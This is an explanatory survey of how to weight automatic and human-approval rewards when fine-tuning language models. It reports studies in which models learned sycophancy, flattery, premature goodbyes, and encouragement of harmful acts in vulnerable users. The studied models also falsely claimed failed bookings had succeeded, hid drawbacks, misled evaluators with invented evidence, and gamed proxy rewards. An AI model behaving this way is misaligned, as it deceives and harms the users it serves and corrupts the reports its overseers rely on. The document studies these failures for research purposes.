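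Suppose two normalised rewards have weights of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.98. Their weighted sum has a covariance of 1.29 with the first reward and 1.28 with the second, so giving the second a lower weight makes almost no difference. Whitening overcorrects by putting effective weights of 2.94 and −2.01 on the two rewards, which rewards the policy for lowering the second. Olaleye and colleagues prove that, for weights *a* > *b* > 0, this reversal happens whenever the correlation exceeds 2*ab*/(*a*² + *b*²), which is 0.55 here.

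Olaleye and colleagues saw this happen in training on GSM8K, where a format reward with a weight of 0.3 was available only for correct answers and so nearly duplicated the accuracy reward. With whitening, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. On tool calling with three rewards, whitening gave 3.8% more training reward than GDPO, but accuracy on new prompts was 0.438 against GDPO's 0.446, which was not a statistically significant difference. Besides whitening, the method normalised across the batch instead of within groups, so whitening may not explain the gain in training reward. They advise developers to merge near-duplicate rewards or leave them unwhitened. Nobody seems to have tested whitening on an automatic metric paired with human ratings.

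### Normalisation magnifies noise

Dividing a signal by its standard deviation enlarges its errors as much as its information. Suppose the real quality of the answers in a group has a standard deviation of 0.03, and the rating score adds unrelated errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Differences in quality then account for only 0.03²/(0.03² + 0.1²), or about 8%, of the variance in the ratings, and normalising the ratings doesn't change that share.

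Separate normalisation changes how much rating noise reaches the policy. If the developer adds these ratings, at equal weight, to a test result with a standard deviation of 0.5, rating noise makes up about 4% of the variance in the advantage. After GDPO normalises the two rewards separately, the ratings account for half the variance, which matches their nominal weight, but rating noise makes up 46% of the total and real differences in rated quality only 4%.

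Such a low share of signal seems plausible for human ratings. Only about half of the variance in Chaganty and colleagues' summary ratings was signal. Answers that one policy writes to one prompt are probably more alike than summaries from different systems, which would lower the share further.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the problem also affects GRPO with a single reward. It derives a lower bound on the error of each prompt's update. For a given amount of noise, this bound is inversely proportional to the reward's variance within the group, so it quadruples if the variance falls to a quarter.

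The effect is larger for continuous scores than for yes-or-no checks. Olaleye and colleagues note that with four answers, a yes-or-no reward that varies at all has a standard deviation of 0.50 or 0.58, so the division changes little, whereas a reward model's scores can differ by tiny amounts. NVIDIA's *DLER GDPO*, the project page for Liu and colleagues' method, shows code that adds 0.0001 to each standard deviation before dividing. This prevents division by zero, but scores with a spread of only 0.001 are still scaled up to about 91% of full size.

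A safer choice may be to divide each signal by its spread over the whole batch, so that small differences within a group of nearly identical answers stay small. Hugging Face offers this option for the total reward. Replacing scores with ranks discards doubtful magnitudes but doesn't solve the noise problem, because four almost equal answers still get ranks 1 to 4. Setting weights from the spread can make the problem worse. *SAW* (2026) weights each reward in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean, and rating errors would raise that ratio just as real differences do.

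### Missing ratings

So far, every answer has had a rating. If people have rated only one answer in a group of eight, the trainer needs a way to handle the other seven.

Counting missing ratings as zero can erase the difference between a high rating and a low one. NVIDIA's GDPO code converts missing scores to zeros before it normalises. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rated answer then gets a human advantage of about +2.47 and each unrated answer gets −0.35. These numbers are almost the same whether the person gave the answer 0.9 or 0.1, so the policy learns to write answers like the one that someone happened to rate. On a scale from −1 to 1, the advantage would still reflect the rating's sign but not its size.

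NVIDIA's code for GRPO leaves missing scores out of the sum, which is the same as adding zero, so a rated answer still gains or loses points that the unrated answers in its group can't. Hugging Face recommends this approach for a different case, in which a mathematics checker returns no score on coding prompts. There, every answer in the group lacks the score, so none gains an unfair advantage.

To skip missing ratings properly, the trainer has to compare rated answers only with other rated answers to the same prompt. Each group of answers to a prompt therefore needs at least two ratings, and rating whole groups is simpler. Some developers instead train each signal on its own set of prompts. In either case, if people rate 1% of groups, their ratings directly affect only about 1% of groups, whatever the value of *w*.

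Reweighting can make up for missing ratings on average. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (2025) describes an estimator that divides each observed reward by the probability of observing it, so a rating that had a 1% chance of being observed counts 100 times. The few ratings then produce large, noisy updates, and the method discards the unrated samples. Its probabilities also depend only on the context, which here would be the prompt. If annoyed users rate answers more often than satisfied ones, the chance of a rating also depends on the rating itself. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) treats this case, known as "missing not at random", where knowing the situation and the action is not enough to correct the imbalance.

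Most developers fill the gaps in human ratings with a reward model, which scores every answer but can shrink the spread of the scores. A regression model that explains a quarter of the variance in ratings gives predictions with half the ratings' standard deviation, so a spread of 0.1 becomes 0.05. If the trainer adds raw scores, the human signal loses half of its remaining influence. When a group mixes real ratings with predictions, the real ratings also tend to be more extreme and so get larger advantages.

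### Rewards that every answer earns

When every answer in a group earns the same reward, that reward contributes nothing at any weight. This is common with verifiers. If each answer has a 90% chance of passing, all eight answers in a group pass 43% of the time. At a 50% pass rate, all eight get the same result less than 1% of the time.

GRPO and GDPO treat the remaining signal differently. In GRPO, the ratings then supply all the variation in the total, and the division scales it up to full size, so the ratings determine the whole advantage in that group even with *w* = 0.01. The effective weight of the ratings and the influence of their noise therefore rise as the policy gets better at passing the tests. In GDPO, the ratings keep their small weight, and that group has little influence on the batch. *JudgePanel* (2026) criticises GDPO for this because the weight of a saturated reward doesn't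 pass to the harder rewards that could still improve.

A *nearly* saturated reward can keep too much influence. Suppose seven of eight answers meet a length limit. Normalising each reward separately gives the eighth an advantage of −2.47 on length. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this influence by multiplying each weight by (1 − *s*)^γ, where *s* is the reward's batch average as a share of its possible range. If two rewards are set to the same weight and γ = 0.75, the one at 95% of its range ends up with about a sixth of the weight of the one at 40%.

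A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this rule on correctness and brevity averaged 49.9% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, against 42.6% with GDPO and 33.2% with GRPO. Its answers were longer than with GDPO, at 856 tokens against 487. The rule might suit human ratings less well, because people may rarely give top marks. It would then keep the weight on their ratings high even if the policy had little left to learn from them.

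A weight can also have little effect when one goal is much easier to meet than the other. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on a 4,000-token length limit from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. On AIME problems, the share of answers over the limit moved by no more than 1.3 percentage points with either GRPO or GDPO. It clearly rose only when the weight reached 0.25. Writing short answers is much easier than writing correct ones, and in a related run a smaller model reached an almost full length score within about 100 steps. The weight had a steadier effect when they gave the length reward only for correct answers.

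### Measuring the effective weight

Hugging Face's trainer already logs some of the relevant numbers: the mean and standard deviation of each reward, and the share of samples whose group has no spread in reward. But a standard deviation over a whole batch includes differences between prompts, which disappear when the trainer subtracts each group's mean. To see the weight that takes effect, a developer needs the spread within groups, multiplied by the weight that was set.

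The next check is to subtract the group mean from each signal's scores and correlate the result with the final advantage. In the first example, this gives 0.98 for the tests and 0.20 for the ratings. When signals overlap, correlations can mislead, because even a signal with zero weight can correlate with the advantage through the other one. If the trainer adds the scores first, the developer can instead compute each signal's share of the variance within groups:

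share*ₖ* = *wₖ*·Cov(r*ₖ*, R) / Var(R).

These shares add up to 100%, although one can be negative if the signals conflict. In the example, they are 96% for the tests and 4% for the ratings.

*DVAO* (2026) measures influence by the derivative of the advantage with respect to each raw score, which shows how much a slightly higher score would change an answer's advantage. Joarder and colleagues instead compared gradients, the changes that each signal would make to the policy. They split the training loss into one part per signal and measured how strongly each part pushed on the probabilities of the words in the sampled answers. This takes little compute because it doesn't require tracing the effect back through the whole network. When they added the signals before normalising them, the gradient from the confidence signal was 10 to 20 times as large as the one from the agreement signal, despite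 their equal weights. Normalising the signals separately made the two gradients similar in size.

A large gradient can still be mostly noise. To check, a developer can collect a second, independent rating for every answer in some groups. The correlation between the two sets of ratings within those groups estimates how much of their variance is signal. In the noise example, it would be only about 0.08. A developer can test a reward model in a similar way by comparing its scores with fresh human ratings of the same answers, again within groups.

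## What happens when human approval gets more weight?

Few developers have published an experiment that changes the weight on real people's approval and then tests the resulting models on real users. Meta did this with its chatbot, Meta AI, whose users can put a heart on any message. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages get one, the same rate as the ratings in the summariser example. When Meta gave hearts more weight in training, the chatbot received more of them but became less helpful and too quick to say goodbye.

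### Meta's test of three weights

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they predict whether people come back. When a new user's rate of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The researchers then trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters to predict hearts from a million conversations, 100,000 of which included a heart. They treated every message without a heart as a negative example, although many users probably never react to anything.

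This reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts that Meta saw in live tests. But it was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

The training also used a reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Both had learned from paid annotators' judgements, so the experiment compared different weightings of users' approval and annotators' judgements, with no verifier or text-overlap metric. The results may therefore not carry over to a blend with an automatic reward. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which was 0%, 9% or 23% of the total weight.

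| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Share of total weight | 0% | 9% | 23% |
| Change in heart rate (95% interval) | – | +9.7% (+0.7% to +19%) | +28% (+19% to +37%) |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each reward model scored only its own set of prompts, so on the prompts scored for hearts, no helpfulness score counted against a response that ended the conversation too early. The policy, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, wrote four responses to each prompt, and training used the highest-scoring one. The weight presumably controlled how strongly the winning responses to the heart prompts changed the network, which all the prompts share.

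In the live test, each version of the chatbot answered at least a million prompts. If users gave hearts to 0.1% of the baseline's responses, a million prompts would produce about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The intervals in the table treat every prompt as independent. But Meta assigned whole users to each version, and one user can leave many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger and the gain at the moderate weight could be close to zero.

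Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model was trained on pairs of responses, so the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. If we treat the scores as Bradley-Terry scores, a gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%.

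People often use a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye several turns in a row, for instance when a user typed gibberish. But goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. Even if messages containing "bye" were still twice as likely to get a heart, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would raise the heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and response length hardly changed.

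Han and colleagues saw reward hacking in the aggressive version but not in the moderate one, where they found no repeated goodbyes. But about 62% of the rise in "bye" had already happened at a weight of 0.1, compared with about 35% of the rise in hearts. Both versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. So the policy's behaviour had changed considerably before anyone reading its conversations noticed a problem.

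Across the three weights tested, more weight on hearts went with more hearts and lower helpfulness scores. The shape of the curve is much less certain. Hearts rose by about 9 percentage points for each 0.1 of weight in both steps, which fits a straight line, but given the interval for the moderate version, anywhere from almost none of the total gain to two-thirds of it could have come in the first step. The test also can't show where between 0 and 0.1 the follow-up questions began to disappear, or whether a weight above 0.3 would eventually have reduced hearts. Only one model was trained at each weight, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

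### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with people or flattered them when it shouldn't have. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

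OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including the use of memory and fresher data, together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed. Because OpenAI didn't publish how it weighted the reward signals, outsiders can't tell how much influence the thumbs ratings had, or whether they would have caused the problem without the other changes.

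Under group normalisation, adding a new signal reduces the influence of the existing ones even if their weights stay the same. OpenAI hasn't said how it combines its signals, so this is only one possible explanation.

OpenAI's offline evaluations before the release generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, the few people who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up had an advantage. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

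OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, went further in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Thumbs-down data seem easier to defend, since OpenAI finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### How a mild preference for agreement grows

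People reward flattery less consistently than these two cases might suggest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far responses in three datasets of human choices agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website compare the answers of two models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries.

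Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference depends partly on who the raters are and what they are asked to do. A developer who gives human ratings more weight may therefore get more flattery or slightly less, depending on where the ratings come from.

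Training can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how fast this happens from the exact optimum described earlier. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference model agrees with it with probability *p*. Let G be the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting the user. When optimisation is weak, training changes the probability of agreement by approximately

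*p*(1 − *p*)·G/β.

If G is positive, agreement with the false belief becomes more common. The increase is small if the reference model rarely agrees, because *p*(1 − *p*) is small. It is nearly three times as large at *p* = 0.5 as at *p* = 0.1.

The gap in a blended reward is the weighted average of the two signals' gaps, G = (1 − *w*)·G_P + *w*·G_H. Suppose an answer checker scores corrections 0.8 higher on average, while a reward model trained on human ratings scores agreement 0.2 higher. Agreement then increases only if *w* is above 0.8. But on a prompt with no checkable answer, G_P is zero, and any positive weight on the human signal makes agreement more common. An automatic reward might therefore prevent flattery about arithmetic but not about a user's business plan. The approximation can fail under strong optimisation, because a few agreeing responses with very high scores can outweigh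 the averages.

Shapira and colleagues measured these gaps in public reward models, using factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the reward model gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. When they sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. They derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the increase, but they haven't tested it in training.

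They also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the response, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer a response that repeats it. Heart and thumb ratings in a chatbot nearly always come from the person who wrote the prompt, so if the conjecture is right, a developer would have to give them less weight than an independent annotator's ratings.

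Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence from real people on training with ratings alone (*w* = 1) in *PRISM-X*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings that 1,500 people had given in 2023, using DPO and a version of it that adapts to each user. In 2025, 530 of the same people talked to the original and trained models without knowing which was which. They rated the trained models 4 to 6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

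A language model then graded the conversations on scales from 1 to 10. The trained models scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, which includes presenting oneself as a friend and claiming shared experiences. They also scored 0.46 higher on specificity, meaning concrete advice instead of platitudes. With length held constant, ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity and 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy. Multiplying these figures by the changes in behaviour gives a rough estimate that specificity added about 2.2 points to the ratings and sycophancy about 1.1. The estimate relies on correlations, but it suggests that the models learned something useful from the ratings as well as flattery.

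### How a policy can game its raters

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when users' approval is the main training signal and some users are easy to exploit. Other language models played the users. In each round, the policy talked to these simulated users, collected good and bad ratings, and trained on them with a method called KTO, which doesn't need pairs of responses. The policy started as a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in all four of the settings they tried:

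- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as using drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The policy learned to encourage them.
- When users asked for a booking, the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. The policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of it.
- Users who were unsure about a harmful action, such as trying smoking, gave better ratings later if they went ahead. The policy learned to leave out the drawbacks.
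- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

At first every simulated user was exploitable, which is unrealistic. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of exploitable users to 2% and gave them background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while treating the other 98% properly.

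The formula for the exact optimum helps explain why so few users are enough. It applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt here includes the user's background. If the policy can distinguish exploitable users by their background, the response that gets the highest reward from one of them doesn't depend on how other users rate. Having fewer exploitable users may slow learning, but it doesn't change which responses to them are rewarded.

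The same reasoning may explain why harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly declined when Williams and colleagues took up to 75% of the training data from two safety datasets. The safety examples involved other prompts, so they didn't directly oppose the exploitable users' ratings. The trained models scored better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made them look safer than they were.

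Filtering the training data worked better, but not reliably. A second language model removed conversations it classified as harmful before the policy trained on them. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the policy then more often discouraged users from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

All of these raters were simulated, and simulated raters can differ a lot from real people. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate each of their participants. It picked the participant's favourite model in 40% of trials when it read that person's own conversations, and in 32% when it held its own conversations instead. Guessing would give 25%, and people's own rankings and ratings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. So Williams and colleagues' experiments show that training will exploit ratings of this kind if they exist, but they don't show how many real users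 give such ratings.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested real evaluators but didn't use their judgements in training. In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. 35 experienced readers then had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. They judged two policies. One was optimised against a reward model that predicted people's judgements of such arguments, and the other against a reward model built from Chatbot Arena choices.

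In the other task, 10 students had ten minutes to check a program. The training reward was automatic and imitated human checking. A pilot study had found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

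After training, evaluators approved more of the outputs (6.0 and 9.4 percentage points more for answers to questions, and 14.3 points more for programs), but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the reward model for arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the one built from Chatbot Arena. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained policy supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the evaluators' own tests.

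A failed replication has since weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward models were given no passage. The policy therefore had little chance of finding the right answer, and the reward models could not recognise one, so training could reward only persuasive arguments.

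Chandna and colleagues repeated the training against the Chatbot Arena reward model, using a newer Llama model and giving both models the passages they needed. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They tested only one setting and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found a less severe flaw in the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

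Wen and colleagues' measurements still show that people accepted more wrong answers after training, but the cause may have been the missing information more than the reliance on human approval. This fits the earlier three-answer example, where a policy is more likely to game a signal if no available answer does well on everything. Carroll worked on both this replication and the experiments with simulated users. He and his co-authors still consider the underlying risk plausible. They find the evidence weak for annotators' ratings, but say that users' feedback has already led to the problem in real products.

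### Why few ratings make a reward model easier to exploit

In Meta's test, the policy earned real hearts, though sometimes in unhelpful ways. When ratings are scarce, a policy can instead earn high *predicted* ratings for outputs that people would dislike. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with simulated labels because enough human ones would have been too expensive. A large "gold" reward model labelled pairs of outputs in place of people, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and a policy trained on the smaller models' scores. The gold model's scores could then be used to check whether the policy had really improved.

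As training went on, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold score = *d*·(*a* − *b*·log *d*),

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and its data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), so small changes in *b* matter a lot. With made-up values of *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the gold score peaks at 7.4, when the KL divergence is about 55. If *b* rises to 1.25, it peaks at only 5.1, when the divergence is about 16. A developer who trained to a divergence of 55 in both cases would get the best possible policy in one and an overoptimised policy in the other.

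Random errors explain part of this. A policy that selects outputs with high predicted ratings selects partly for real quality and partly for errors that raise the prediction. If the errors are independent of quality and both follow a bell curve, the real gain is the predicted gain multiplied by Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error)). When the two variances are equal, half the predicted gain is real. But Gao and colleagues point out that under these assumptions the real score would never fall, so random errors alone can't explain the decline. One likely cause is that the policy drifts away from the reward model's training data, which covers fewer kinds of output when ratings are few.

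Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference.

The summariser example, with 100 ratings for 100,000 summaries, is far below this threshold. At one rating per thousand, a developer would need 2 million summaries to collect 2,000 ratings. Even 2,000 ratings might not be enough with real people, because the gold model's preference labels always matched its scores, whereas human raters often disagree with one another.

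At a fixed β, giving the human signal more weight increases the pressure to raise predicted ratings. With few ratings, quality might therefore improve as *w* rises to some value and then fall. With more ratings, the peak might come at a higher *w*. No public experiment seems to have measured this curve with real people. A larger KL penalty may do little to prevent the fall. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. DeepSeek similarly limited how long R1 trained on its preference reward, using it only in the last 400 steps.

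More recent work suggests that extra ratings bring diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), published in September, also used simulated labels, from a gold model with 70 billion parameters and smaller models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Performance grew roughly in proportion to

√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit. If K is the smaller one, more ratings don't help. If log M is, letting the policy move further from the reference model doesn't help.

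The paper compares the problem to picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve using noisy comparisons. The best of 1,000 draws is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million only about 4.9. By the formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would increase the gain from training by at most about 41%. The first few thousand ratings therefore help far more than the same number added later.

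User ratings are also less convenient than these comparisons, because a heart or a thumbs-up applies to one response and doesn't show what the same user would have thought of another. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by splitting the pairs in a public dataset and keeping one randomly chosen response from each. A reward model trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the pairs, and the difference became marginal above 100,000 examples.

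Meta's heart model had plenty of data by these standards, and its predictions mostly held up. Its average score rose by 18% at the moderate weight and 33% at the aggressive one, while real hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The model overestimated both gains, as one would expect after training against it, but it correctly predicted that the aggressive weight would produce the larger gain. More hearts to learn from might have made its predictions more accurate, but it would still have rewarded goodbyes, because users did put hearts on them.

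## What happens when the automatic reward gets more weight?

A policy that trains mostly on an automatic reward often gets better at first, because many changes that raise the score also improve the output. With longer training or a more capable model, the score can keep rising while quality falls. The score's initial agreement with human judgment is a poor guide to when this will happen. It matters more whether the policy can find outputs that score well but that people would dislike.

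### Summaries tuned to an overlap metric

In an early example, *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used two losses to train a network to summarise news articles. The metric loss made a sampled summary more probable if its ROUGE-L score was higher than that of the network's default summary. The imitation loss taught the network to predict a human-written reference summary word by word. Both losses used the same reference summaries, and there were no human ratings.

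The blend was *L* = γ·*L*_metric + (1 − γ)·*L*_imitation, with γ = 0.9984. That corresponds to a *w* of 0.0016, but Paulus and colleagues describe γ as a correction for the different sizes of the two losses, so imitation probably had far more than 0.16% of the influence. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written them.

| Trained on | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
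|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.3 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Metric only | 41.2 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.9 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The metric-only model had the highest scores on both metrics and by far the lowest ratings. Its summaries tended to end in short, broken sentences. One summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, even though it included the fragments "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." The blended model's summary of the same article scored 44.0 and read better, but it still contained the nonsensical claim that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain".

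Training on a blend of the metric and imitation beat imitation alone on every measure in the table, so the metric helped as long as something else kept the sentences readable. Paulus and colleagues report ratings for only one weighting of the blend, so the experiment doesn't show how much further they could have lowered the weight on imitation before readability collapsed.

Stiennon and colleagues later compared ROUGE with reward models trained on human choices. They sampled several summaries of each post, kept the one with the highest score and asked labellers to judge it. Sampling more summaries optimises the score more strongly. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. The reward models also remained informative on pairs of summaries from a policy trained on human feedback, matching labellers' preferences 62% of the time, while ROUGE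 did no better than chance.

A fairly small number of ratings may be enough to train a better policy than an automatic metric does. Stiennon and colleagues cite work by Böhm and colleagues, who learned a reward from ratings of 2,500 news summaries. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on that reward to those from a policy trained on ROUGE. But these comparisons put all the weight on either the ratings or the metric, and don't test the weights in between.

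### Simulated tasks with a known true reward

To see when quality starts to fall, researchers need a true reward they can measure throughout training. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) programmed one for each of four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained policies on nine flawed proxies for these true rewards, with no human raters involved.

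| What was wrong with the proxy | Example | Cases where true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right terms, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| A different quantity in place of the goal | Average speed instead of commute time | 3 of 4 |
| Measurement in too few places | Speed only near a merge | 1 of 1 |

Wrong weights did the least damage, which is mildly reassuring for a developer choosing *w*. But those proxies contained every term of the true reward, whereas a blend of a text-overlap metric and a reward model may omit something people want, whatever the weight. The count of one in four may also be too low. Pan and colleagues don't list the Atari proxy with wrong weights as a failure, but when they trained the policy on that proxy for longer, its true reward rose and then fell.

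In four of the five failures, true reward dropped suddenly once the policy's network passed a certain size. In one traffic task, the policy controlled a car joining a highway and earned reward for the average speed of all the cars. Policies with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, but policies with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the highway, but it left the people in the stopped car unable to continue their trip.

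The pandemic proxy reward counted public health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger policy networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see signs of an outbreak. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues' true reward penalises restrictions that seem unjustified to the public.

In the diabetes task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger policies lowered the risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger policies' treatment still cost more overall. Many people would accept the higher cost for a healthier patient, so whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer wanted.

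A developer who tests a weight for the automatic metric on a small model and then uses it on a large one could therefore get no warning. Greater capability doesn't always cause harm, though. Another Atari proxy reward encouraged the plane to survive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger policies flew better, survived longer and so scored more points, although some exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

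Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward, both early in training and when the proxy was highest. The correlation was usually lower later but still clearly positive, even in some tasks where the policy was gaming the proxy. It was still informative, because the pairs of proxy and true rewards with the highest correlations showed no gaming, and those with negative correlations showed the most.

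### Why agreement before training isn't enough

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average rewards, this means that there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

They give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives one point for each room never reverses a true ranking. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy gives a higher score to cleaning the attic and the bedroom than to cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1), although the kitchen is worth more (3 against 2.5). So wrong weights on the right terms can be harmless up to a point.

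This leeway disappears if policies can randomise, as language models do. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are then hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. A policy's average reward is linear in the probabilities of its outputs, so unless one reward is a rescaled copy of the other, some small shift in probability raises one average and lowers the other.

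According to an earlier result, any finite set of policies has a useful proxy that is unhackable but doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result, which fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) all lie on one line. A developer also can't use the result to determine whether a particular metric is safe for choosing between a few saved models.

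By this definition, a blend of automatic and human scores is hackable at every *w*, unless it ranks all policies exactly as true quality does. This makes the definition too strict to help a developer choose between *w* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.9. Skalse and colleagues accept that it is conservative and that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

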